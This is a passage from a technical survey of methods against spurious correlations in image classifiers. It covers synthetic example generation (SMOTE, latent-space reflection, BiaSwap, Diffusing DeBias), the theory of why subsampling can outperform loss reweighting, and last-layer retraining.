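The oldest widely used method for making examples is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced in *SMOTE*. It was designed for class imbalance. It picks an example x from the rare class, finds its nearest neighbours within that class (typically five), chooses one of them, x′, at random, and creates

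x_new = x + λ (x′ − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new example lies on the line segment between the two real ones. On a mammography dataset, Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE with plain copying, using decision trees as classifiers. At high rates of oversampling, copying produced much larger trees that recognised fewer of the rare cases.

*A point process model for rare event detection* (2022) points out that SMOTE ignores the other class, so it can create ambiguous examples where the classes overlap. SMOTE also does little about dataset bias if it uses only class labels. Most waterbird images have water in the background, so most of the new points interpolated between them would too. Applying SMOTE to the group of waterbirds on land requires background labels, and every new point would still be a mixture of two of the same 56 images. If the group is empty, SMOTE can't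 create new points because it has no images to interpolate between.

Pixels are also a poor space for interpolation, because the midpoint of two photographs looks like a double exposure. In a good latent space, the midpoint of two codes can correspond to a plausible image. Such a space also allows changing one attribute of an example while keeping the rest.

### Reflecting a code in a generator's latent space

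Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, made missing combinations by altering the latent codes of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which turns random vectors (the latent codes) into images, against a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. They trained their GAN on CelebA, with codes of 512 numbers. Because the training data was biased, the latent space was biased too. For example, if people with glasses often wear hats in the data, moving a code in the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat as well.

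The method works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 images from random codes. Label each one with ordinary classifiers trained on the real data, one for the target label (such as "wearing a hat") and one for the spurious attribute (such as glasses).
2. Fit two linear classifiers that predict these labels directly from the code z. They give the scores s_y = w_y · z + b_y for the label and s_a = w_a · z + b_a for the attribute, where w_y and w_a have length 1. The codes with a score of zero form a hyperplane, the boundary between "yes" and "no".
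3. For each new random code z, find a code z′ with the same label score and the opposite attribute score.
4. Add the images from both codes to the real training data. Give both the label that the ordinary classifier assigned to the first, since that classifier is less reliable on rare combinations.

The simplest way to reverse the attribute score is to reflect z across the attribute's hyperplane, which gives z − 2s_a w_a. But this also changes the label score by −2s_a ρ, where ρ = w_a · w_y is the cosine of the angle between the attribute and label directions. The label score stays the same only if these directions are perpendicular.

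The solution is to move along the part of w_a that is perpendicular to w_y, which is d = w_a − ρw_y. A step along d does not affect the label score, because w_y · d = ρ − ρ = 0. It changes the attribute score by w_a · d = 1 − ρ² per unit of d. The attribute score has to change by −2s_a in total, so

z′ = z − [2s_a / (1 − ρ²)] · (w_a − ρw_y)

This is the shortest move that meets both conditions. Its length is 2|s_a| / √(1 − ρ²), which grows as the two directions become more alike. For a code with an attribute score of 1, the length is 2 when ρ = 0, 2.5 when ρ = 0.6 and 6.4 when ρ = 0.95. If the label and the attribute always occurred together, the two linear classifiers would learn from identical labels, so ρ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Reweighting also fails in this extreme case.

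### Results on CelebA

Ramaswamy and colleagues used gender as the spurious attribute and trained classifiers for 26 other attributes, each on the real images plus 160,000 generated pairs. They sorted the attributes by the quality of their labels. Some labels seemed inconsistent, and others seemed to follow different standards for men and women (for example, men labelled "young" often looked older than women labelled "not young"). The table gives average precision, a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on a decision threshold, and the gender gap, which is the difference between men and women in the share of positive examples the classifier misses. All figures are in per cent.

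| Attribute labels | Precision, real data only | Precision, with pairs | Gender gap, real data only | Gender gap, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (14) | 83.9 | 83.0 | 16.7 ± 5.0 | 13.9 ± 5.2 |
| Different standards by gender (6) | 78.6 | 77.8 | 25.7 ± 3.5 | 23.4 ± 3.6 |
| Inconsistent (6) | 66.3 | 65.2 | 21.5 ± 4.4 | 16.5 ± 4.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gap overlap in every row. But the gap narrowed for 21 of the 26 attributes, which would be unlikely by chance, and precision fell for all 26. The method appears to improve fairness slightly while slightly reducing accuracy.

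Weighting the real images reduced the gap far more than generated pairs did. On the 20 attributes in the first two rows, the average gap was about 19 points with ordinary training, 16.7 with generated pairs and 5.7 with weighting. But weighting also lowered precision more (to 79.6%, compared with 81.5% for the pairs), and by another measure it seemed to have overcorrected, biasing the predictions in the opposite direction.

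The generated pairs also helped least where a combination was rarest. Ramaswamy and colleagues built versions of CelebA in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the people labelled as having high cheekbones were of one gender, and trained a new generator on each. The pairs changed the gap from 7.0 to 6.6 points at 50%, from 19.6 to 19.4 at 70%, and from 31.3 to 32.9 at 90%. One reason may be that the latent directions are hard to learn from so few examples. For blond hair, the linear classifier's average precision was 82.7% on generated women and 19.8% on generated men. Part of that difference is expected, because average precision tends to fall when positive examples are rare, but the method relies on this classifier to keep the hair colour fixed when it turns a blond woman into a man.

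The method needs few attribute labels. With 10 images labelled for gender, the average gap on four attributes was 11.1 points, compared with 9.6 when all 162,770 images were labelled, a difference within the margin of error.

### Shuffling bias vectors within a batch

Lee and colleagues recombine vectors inside the classifier, without a generator. Two encoders process each image. One is meant to produce an *intrinsic* vector, which describes the features that define the class, and the other a *bias* vector. Two linear classifiers each predict the label from both vectors joined end to end.

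The bias branch trains like the biased network in Learning from Failure, and the intrinsic branch trains like the debiased one, with the same relative-difficulty weight. Each branch's loss updates only its own encoder. After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the bias vectors within each batch, which joins one image's intrinsic vector to another image's bias vector. The intrinsic classifier has to predict the first image's label, and the bias classifier has to predict the second's.

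Shuffling creates many bias-conflicting examples. In Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them. After shuffling, each digit has only about a one in ten chance of receiving its class's usual colour, so about 230 of the 256 combinations conflict with the bias. If the vectors separate the two attributes perfectly, shuffling achieves the independence target. The digit shapes come from the whole batch, so they are much more varied than those in the few real bias-conflicting images.

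Early in training, however, a bias vector still contains some of the digit's shape, so joining the bias vector of a 3 to the intrinsic vector of a 7 would produce an example that is partly a 3 but is labeled 7. With 1% bias-conflicting images, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 74.0% without shuffling, 72.3% with shuffling from the start, and 81.7% with shuffling after 10,000 steps.

The next table compares the full method with ERM and Learning from Failure on unbiased test images, in per cent.

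| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | ERM | Learning from Failure | Shuffled bias vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| | 2% | 65.9 | 71.0 | 84.8 |
| | 1% | 52.1 | 61.9 | 81.7 |
| | 0.5% | 35.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| | 2% | 30.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| | 1% | 25.8 | 33.1 | 36.5 |
| | 0.5% | 23.1 | 28.6 | 30.0 |

On coloured digits, the method beats Learning from Failure by 9 to 20 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the lead is only 1 to 3 points, often no more than the variation between runs. The third dataset, BFFHQ, contains face photographs to be classified as young or old. Nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men, and 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting. On bias-conflicting faces, ERM reached 56.9% accuracy, Learning from Failure 62.2% and the full method 63.9%. Shuffling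 helps most when the bias is a simple colour that is easy to separate from the shape.

### BiaSwap: making the images

In *BiaSwap*, Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) generate complete images instead of vectors. They first train a deliberately biased classifier and use its errors and confidence to sort the training images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups. A swapping autoencoder then splits each image into a content code and a style code. It combines the content of a bias-aligned image with the style of a bias-conflicting one, for example turning a young woman into a young man who is still smiling and wearing sunglasses. They train the final classifier on the real and swapped images together.

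The ordinary swapping autoencoder learns style from random patches of an image. BiaSwap chooses patches from the regions that the biased classifier uses most, so that the swap mainly transfers the shortcut.

Kim and colleagues tested it on an earlier version of BFFHQ with 1% bias-conflicting images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Bias-aligned faces | Bias-conflicting faces |
|---|---|---|
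| ERM | 98.6 | 51.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| BiaSwap | 99.1 | 58.9 |

BiaSwap's main advantage is in the first column. Learning from Failure gained under five points on bias-conflicting faces but lost almost 39 on bias-aligned ones, where BiaSwap lost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest that heavy weighting leaves a network undertrained on bias-aligned images. Still, 58.9% is a poor result on a task with two possible answers.

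An ablation showed that both parts of the method mattered. Choosing patches at random lowered accuracy on bias-conflicting faces to 51.2%. Pairing images without first sorting them lowered it to 45.0%, below ERM, because most swaps were then between two bias-aligned images and produced more bias-aligned images.

The method therefore depends on real bias-conflicting images to supply the style. The training set of BAR, a dataset of photographs of six human actions, has none, because each action appears only in its typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. BiaSwap had to treat the less typical training images as bias-conflicting instead. It scored 52.4% on test images with unusual settings, compared with 49.6% for ERM and 52.1% for Learning from Failure.

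### Diffusing DeBias: making the bias more common

A generator trained on biased data tends to reproduce the bias. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to generate images in which the spurious attribute is even more common than in the training data, then trains a model on them to detect the bias.

Just Train Twice has to stop its first stage early, before the model memorises the training images. This approach avoids that problem because its model has never seen the real images.

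Ciranni and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. They train it from scratch on the biased data, with the class label as an extra input. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the label y and once without, and combines the estimates:

ε = (1 + w) · ε(x, t, y) − w · ε(x, t)

Here x is the noisy image and t is the step. A larger w pushes the image further towards whatever is typical of the class, which in a biased dataset includes the spurious attribute.

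They generate 1,000 images per class and train a classifier on these alone. They then run it on the real training images and use its errors in two ways. The first method marks an image as bias-conflicting if the classifier gets it wrong with an unusually high loss, then trains a new network with group DRO on the resulting groups. The second is Learning from Failure with this classifier in place of the usual biased network. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst group in Waterbirds and for bias-conflicting faces in the 0.5% version of BFFHQ.

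| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 63.0 |
| Learning from Failure with generated images | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| Group DRO with groups found from generated images | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4 | not reported |

The two Learning from Failure rows use the same weighting rule and differ mainly in the biased model, so the gains of 14 and 8 points suggest that a better biased model helps a great deal. On BFFHQ, both versions scored well above the 63.9% that Lee and colleagues reached by shuffling bias vectors on data with the same share of bias-conflicting examples.

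The match with group DRO on Waterbirds is less secure. It holds for w = 1, but at the other values of w Ciranni and colleagues tried, the Learning from Failure version scored between 87.1% and 89.9%. They used no validation set to regularise training, and they don't explain how they would choose w without test results.

They also report that the classifier separates bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these figures cover all training images, they are unimpressive, because calling every image bias-aligned would score 95% and 99.5%. The worst-group results are better evidence that the sorting works. Training the diffusion model on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, and image quality may suffer when the dataset is small.

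### Entangled attributes

Reflection, shuffling and swapping all assume that the spurious attribute can be changed without changing the features that define the label. Two attributes are *entangled* when a network represents them in the same directions or variables, so that changing one changes the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the scores for other attributes moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they changed gender and tried to hold one target attribute fixed. "Attractive" changed by 0.34 on average and "young" by 0.27, while "wearing a hat" and "grey hair" changed by less than 0.07. The target attribute's score sometimes moved too. It changed by 0.41 on average when they tried to make masculine faces with arched eyebrows, a rare combination, but by only 0.09 for feminine faces without them. These scores come from classifiers trained on the biased data, so some of the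 change may reflect the classifiers' sensitivity to gender.

Lee and colleagues tested their vectors by shuffling the bias vectors at test time. The intrinsic classifier's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 71.4% on Colored MNIST and rose slightly on BFFHQ, from 57.4% to 58.4%. This shows only that the classifier makes little use of the bias vector. Lee and colleagues take it as a sign of good separation, but the intrinsic vector could still contain the bias. The bias branch did learn the bias on Colored MNIST, where it identified colour 98.1% of the time, but on BFFHQ it identified gender only 49.0% of the time, which is about chance level. Faces reconstructed from shuffled vectors do change gender with the bias vector, so it must contain some information about gender, but the separation is clearly much weaker than for colour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains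 difficult for closely correlated attributes such as age and gender.

If the correlation is perfect, the data alone can't show which attribute is which. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained variational autoencoders on digits in which every shape had exactly one colour. When they gave standard models a digit in another shape's colour, the models sometimes changed its shape or colour to match a pairing from the training data. They also cite a proof that no method can learn separate factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions or some supervision.

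They therefore added a small number of labelled examples, showing one shape in all ten colours and one colour on all ten shapes. One part of the loss pulls together the colour variables of two images that share a colour. Another part requires the colour variables to predict the colour and penalises the remaining variables if they predict it too. The same rules apply to shape. The resulting model could generate all 100 combinations of shape and colour, although it had seen fewer than 30 of them.

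A generator can produce combinations missing from its training data, at least for simple images, if it has a few examples in which the attributes vary separately. These examples don't have to include the missing combination. If the Waterbirds dataset had no waterbirds on land, pictures of other birds on land and water backgrounds might be enough, but photographs are much harder to separate into factors than coloured digits.

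### Generator artefacts as shortcuts

Generated images can also introduce a new spurious attribute. Suppose a generator balances Waterbirds by adding 3,442 waterbirds on land and 873 landbirds on water, and leaves a faint trace, such as a slight blur, in every image it makes. A network could then learn to judge by the background and reverse its answer whenever it detects the trace. This rule would be right on 97% of the enlarged training set. On real test images, which have no trace, it would misclassify every bias-conflicting bird, just as the original shortcut would.

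The method of Ramaswamy and colleagues offers some protection because it adds the unaltered image as well as the altered one. The trace therefore appears equally often with each value of the spurious attribute, whatever the label. BiaSwap is more exposed because it adds only the swapped images to the real ones. Neither paper tests for this shortcut directly, but both contain related ablations.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only unaltered generated images to the real data, the gender gap on validation images was 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 with the full pairs. Every fairness measure was also worse than with no generated images. They suggest the generator may have exaggerated the imbalance in CelebA, or the images and their labels may have been too noisy. Discarding pairs whose two images the ordinary classifier labeled differently didn't help, and the gap was 17.4 points.

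Kim and colleagues compared BiaSwap with an older method that repaints training images in random artistic styles. Repainting lowered accuracy on unbiased test images from 48.8% to 40.8% on Colored MNIST and from 74.9% to 69.9% on BFFHQ, while BiaSwap raised it to 83.7% and 79.0%. They attribute the drop partly to the repainted images being unrealistic. But repainting also left the gender of the faces unchanged, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from realism and how much from changing the right attribute.

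Diffusing DeBias largely avoids the problem because its final classifier trains only on real images, so it can't learn artefacts in generated images as a shortcut. Artefacts can still make the biased model less accurate at finding bias-conflicting images. The method also can't supply a combination that is missing from the training data, such as waterbirds on land, because it can only find images that are already there.

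## Why can discarding data work better than weighting it?

Subsampling and weighting can both be used to balance four groups, but they affect large networks differently. In the benchmark by Idrissi and colleagues, SUBG (subsampling) and RWG (weighting) scored almost the same. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, however, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for RWG and only 1.5 for SUBG, leaving RWG 2.3 points ahead of ERM and SUBG 13.2 points ahead.

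### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the loss by class, with ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

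The networks also came to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings gave the same label to a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because majority votes cancel some of the random variation, but the choice of weights seems to have affected the labels about as little as the choice of seed did.

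With the language model BERT, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so they may never notice the effect fading.

When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class, the network still favoured the other class after training. Reducing the larger class's weight by the same factor did not correct this. These experiments weighted classes rather than groups, but the explanation applies to any positive weights.

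### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose a linear classifier gives each example a score f(x) and predicts the class from the score's sign. If the label y is +1 or −1, the example's *margin* is y · f(x), and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is close to e^(−margin) when the margin is large.

Once the classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its parameters doubles every margin and lowers every loss, but doesn't move the boundary between the classes. The loss has no minimum, so the parameters keep growing as training continues.

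Two examples are enough to show what this does to the weights. Put one at −1 with label −1 and weight 1, and the other at +1 with label +1 and weight 100. Let the score be k(x − b), where b is the position of the boundary and k is the steepness. The total loss is roughly

e^(−k(1 + b)) + 100 · e^(−k(1 − b))

For a given k, this is lowest at b = −log(100)/(2k), or about −2.3/k.

| Steepness k | Position of the boundary |
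|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 |
| 50 | −0.046 |
| 500 | −0.005 |

The weight of 100 initially moves the boundary well away from the heavier example, but the boundary returns to the midpoint as the steepness k grows. The steepness grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of weighting fades slowly.

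With more examples, the boundary approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, called the *support vectors*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation of why weights do not matter here. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like placing three copies of it at the same point, and copies do not change any distances. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account, which also covers some non-linear networks that can separate the training data.

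The argument holds only if every weight is positive. Subsampling gives the discarded examples a weight of zero, so it can remove support vectors and move the boundary permanently. Repeating examples, as RWG does, can't do this.

### Memorising the exceptions

The maximum-margin argument explains why weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, but not why that solution relies on the background. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this reliance to the model's tendency to memorise as few examples as possible.

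They trained models of different sizes, weighting the training examples to balance the groups. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to between 1 and 10,000 random features of each image. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, while the models that fitted every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew.

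A small model can't memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to find features that work for them too. A large model can classify most images by their background and memorise the exceptions through *noise features*, details peculiar to a single image. In a very high-dimensional space, the noise in different images points in nearly perpendicular directions, so a model can correct its answer on one training image with almost no effect on any other image, including new images of the same group.

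The choice of features then depends on how many examples each option leaves to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, 90% of them bias-aligned. The core features, which depend on the label, were so noisy that even the best classifier using them alone would get about 16% of examples wrong. The spurious features identified the spurious attribute almost perfectly. These settings imply roughly the following numbers:

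| Training data | Examples to memorise if the model uses core features | If it uses spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples, with any positive weights | 480 | 300 |
| 600 examples in four equal groups | 95 | 300 |

Subsampling reverses the preference because it removes most of the examples that a model using the core features would have to memorise, whereas weighting leaves the number of examples unchanged. With weighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equal in size, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

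They also prove a version of this for a linear model, where the squared size of the parameters measures how much the model has to memorise. This grows with the number of bias-conflicting examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier is the separating model with the smallest parameters, so it uses the spurious feature when bias-conflicting examples are rare enough. Its worst-group error is then at least two thirds. The proof requires over 99.9% of the data to be bias-aligned, far more than in Waterbirds, so it supports the explanation but doesn't predict how large the effect is on real data.

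On the real datasets, subsampling removed the disadvantage of large models. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with weighted examples had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

### A toy example

Idrissi and colleagues adapted the linear model into an example in which the core feature is almost perfect. Each input has one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. The spurious and core features each start as +1 or −1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the noise features start as only random noise with the same standard deviation. The spurious feature is then multiplied by 4, the core feature by 1 and the noise features by 20.

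A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify about one in 10¹¹ examples, so it would not need to memorise any. But a model can reach the same margin using the spurious feature with a parameter only a quarter as large, and gradient descent learns the spurious feature faster because it is larger. The exceptions to the spurious correlation are also easy to memorise because the noise features are large.

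ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise features for the exceptions. In a plot of its predictions, each of these exceptions appears as a small island in a region assigned to the other class. After subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, and the model used the core feature. Weighted sampling also worked, but only if training stopped at the right time, because worst-group accuracy declined after that point. The scales were chosen to produce this behaviour, so the example shows how the failure can happen but doesn't measure its frequency.

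### Larger groups have more extreme examples

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to give an explanation that doesn't involve memorisation.

If two classes on a line are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and centred at −4 and +4, the fairest boundary is at 0. But suppose the first class has 10,000 training examples and the second has 100. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost example of the large class and the leftmost example of the small one. In a given direction, the most extreme of 10,000 normal draws is typically 3.8 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 is about 2.5. The nearest examples are therefore at about −0.2 and 1.5, and the boundary is near 0.67, too close to the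 small class.

Discarding all but 100 examples of the large class makes the two extremes similar, so the boundary is near 0 on average. With uniform distributions, subsampling makes almost no difference, because both samples already extend nearly to the distributions' hard edges, which puts the boundary close to the middle.

With four groups, the imbalance changes the direction of the boundary instead of its position. If the tails of the large groups extend far enough beyond those of the small ones, the small groups contain no support vectors, so removing them would not change the classifier. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the classifier then gives weight to the spurious feature, and that subsampling lowers the worst-group error.

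Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs assume a linear maximum-margin classifier, linearly separable training data, and groups whose distributions are symmetric and differ only in their centres. They compare subsampling with ERM, not with weighting, but under these assumptions positive weights would not change the ERM solution.

The effects in these models can be small. In the example on a line, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.67 raises the small class's error about fourteenfold, but only from 0.003% to 0.04%. The theorem for four normally distributed groups also requires the spurious feature to be weak. With 10,000 examples in each large group and 100 in each small one, its asymptotic condition covers only cases where the spurious feature gets less than an eighth of the true feature's weight. Waterbirds has a strong spurious feature and errors of tens of percentage points, which fits the memorisation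 account better.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested balancing on real features. They reduced a trained network's 2,048 features to four combinations that kept about 99% of the variance, then fitted a linear classifier to those four. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups' features had visible tails, unlike a uniform distribution. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the tails caused the gain.

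### A loss that preserves the weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin^α for margins above 1, where α is a positive constant.

In the earlier two-point example with α = 1, the total loss becomes

1/[k(1 + b)] + 100/[k(1 − b)]

The steepness k now divides both terms equally, so it doesn't affect the best position for the boundary. That position is −0.82 however long training continues, and the heavier example keeps the larger margin.

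Wang and colleagues prove that the weights also affect the final direction of any linear classifier trained with this loss on separable data. They study a case with balanced test data and training data in which one class has τ times as many examples as the other. The usual importance weight for the rare class is τ, but their error bound requires a weight of about τ³. With that weight, the two classes' total gradients stay roughly equal during training. In the high-dimensional limit they consider, the test error falls to zero, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth when the imbalance is large enough. So the ratio q/p, which gives the right average loss, doesn't always give the best classifier.

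Their experiments used cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio and a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 images. They trained the networks to fit every training image. With the usual weights, the new loss gave significantly higher test accuracy than cross-entropy on both datasets. Raising the weights to a power, which increases the ratios between them, helped further. They used a power of 2 for CelebA and 1.5 for cats and dogs, the largest powers that still allowed stable training. The greatest advantage over weighted cross-entropy was 9%.

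This shows that a different loss can make weights useful even in a network that has fitted all its data. Subsampling is still useful, because Wang and colleagues found that ordinary cross-entropy on a subsampled dataset was a strong baseline in both experiments, and they had to tune α and the power of the weights for their own method.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the negative result to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. Their argument is clearest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples:

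1. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input vector, so every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters.
2. The weights affect how much of each input an update adds, but they cannot add any other direction.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach in this way fits every label exactly.

Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore reaches that solution, as ERM does. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

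They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to raise the training error. If the training error can still fall below a small number ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. For classification with logistic loss and a penalty, they show that a wide network that still fits the data closely makes the same predictions as a maximum-margin model, except near the decision boundary.

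This agrees with the earlier group DRO experiments on CelebA, where only a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit raised worst-group accuracy. It also fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that an L2 penalty, which limits the size of the parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also restored some of the effect, but they could not establish why.

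The title of the paper by Zhai and colleagues is broader than its theorems, which cover linear models and very wide networks trained without early stopping. Weighted training can beat ERM if it stops while the weights still affect the model. Zhai and colleagues accept this for some easier tasks but point to studies of real applications where early stopping was not enough. Byrd and Lipton note that with early stopping, the effect of a weight depends on the penalty and the stopping time, so practitioners have to tune all three together. In a later theoretical analysis, Kimura and Hino found that the effect of weights in finite training depends both on how they change the margin and on how well they match the target distribution.

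Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped weighting is partly subsampling in disguise. If RWG draws k times from a group of N examples, it sees on average

N · [1 − (1 − 1/N)^k]

different ones. They estimate that their best CelebA model saw only 44% of the majority examples before it stopped after three epochs. That percentage matches one epoch, however, if an epoch contains as many draws as the dataset has images. Their list of best settings gives about six epochs for CelebA, after which RWG would have seen some 97% of the largest group. The suggestion works better for Waterbirds, where the best model stopped after three epochs and would have seen about 64% of landbirds on land.

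*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, a recent theoretical paper, analyses how regularisation and model size affect the use of spurious features under unweighted ERM. It doesn't settle which weights are best for a network that can fit all its training data.

### Drawing examples more often or scaling their losses

The maximum-margin argument applies equally to repeated draws and larger losses, but the two can affect training differently. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, argue that resampling works better than reweighting when each training step uses only part of the data. They analyse simple examples and report experiments in regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

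A single parameter θ shows how stability can differ. Suppose one example has the loss ½hθ², where h measures the curvature. With learning rate η and weight w, a training step on that example changes θ to

(1 − ηwh) · θ

If ηwh exceeds 2, the step overshoots zero and leaves θ further from it than before. Multiplying the loss of an image of a waterbird on land by its equal-groups weight of 21.4 lowers the largest stable learning rate for a step on that image by a factor of 21. Drawing the image 21 times as often does not change the size of each step.

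Weighting the loss also makes the updates noisier. If gradients are about the same size in every group and each step uses one image, balancing Waterbirds through the loss makes the average squared step about seven times as large as balancing it through sampling. A lower learning rate can compensate, but it slows training for the common groups. This may explain why loss weighting needed such a small learning rate in one of the *Bias Mimicking* experiments. It doesn't explain the advantage of SUBG over RWG, because RWG also balances the groups through sampling.

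### When the smallest group is too small

Subsampling can remove the incentive to use the background, but it also removes evidence about the birds. The synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this cost. Suppose a classifier ignores the spurious features and learns the core features by comparing the averages of the two classes. Its expected accuracy depends on how many examples remain after balancing:

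| Examples in the smallest group | Balanced training set | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 600 | 82% |
| 15 | 60 | 73% |
| 5 | 20 | 66% |

With all 3,000 examples, the same classifier would reach about 84%. Discarding four fifths of the data therefore lowers that figure by less than two points, but discarding 98% lowers it by about eleven. When that much is discarded, a method that keeps all the data and still avoids the spurious features would do much better.

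Subsampling's poor results on CIFAR-S and MultiNLI fit this pattern. Byrd and Lipton therefore suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting only when the training set is large enough.

How large that is depends on what the network has already learned. The 224 images in a balanced Waterbirds set would probably be too few to train a large image network from scratch. They are enough in the benchmark because the network starts with features learned from a much larger image collection, and training only has to adapt them to two kinds of bird.

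## Is it enough to rebalance the last layer?

If a pretrained network already has features that identify birds, it may need balanced data only for its last layer, which combines the features into a decision. *Last-layer retraining* therefore trains the network by ERM on all the biased data, freezes it, and fits a new last layer on a small balanced set. This can work only if ERM learns the useful features but gives them too little weight.

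### What a biased network has learned

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds shown on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

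| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

With the backgrounds removed, even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised about 94% of the birds in its worse class. This conflicts with the *ExMap* test, in which accuracy fell sharply without the backgrounds. The difference may come from what replaced the background. Discussing another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues warn that a network can treat an empty region as evidence for one class, so a blank background isn't always neutral.

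They also found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", the bird contributes +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background contributes +2 for water and −2 for land. A waterbird on land then scores −1, so the network misclassifies it. If the last layer ignored the background, the score would be +1, with no change to the earlier layers.

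### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased training set.
2. Freeze it and compute the features of a held-out set with group labels. For a ResNet50, each image gives 2,048 numbers.
3. Draw a balanced subset by keeping the whole smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
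4. Fit a logistic regression to the features, with an L1 penalty. This adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

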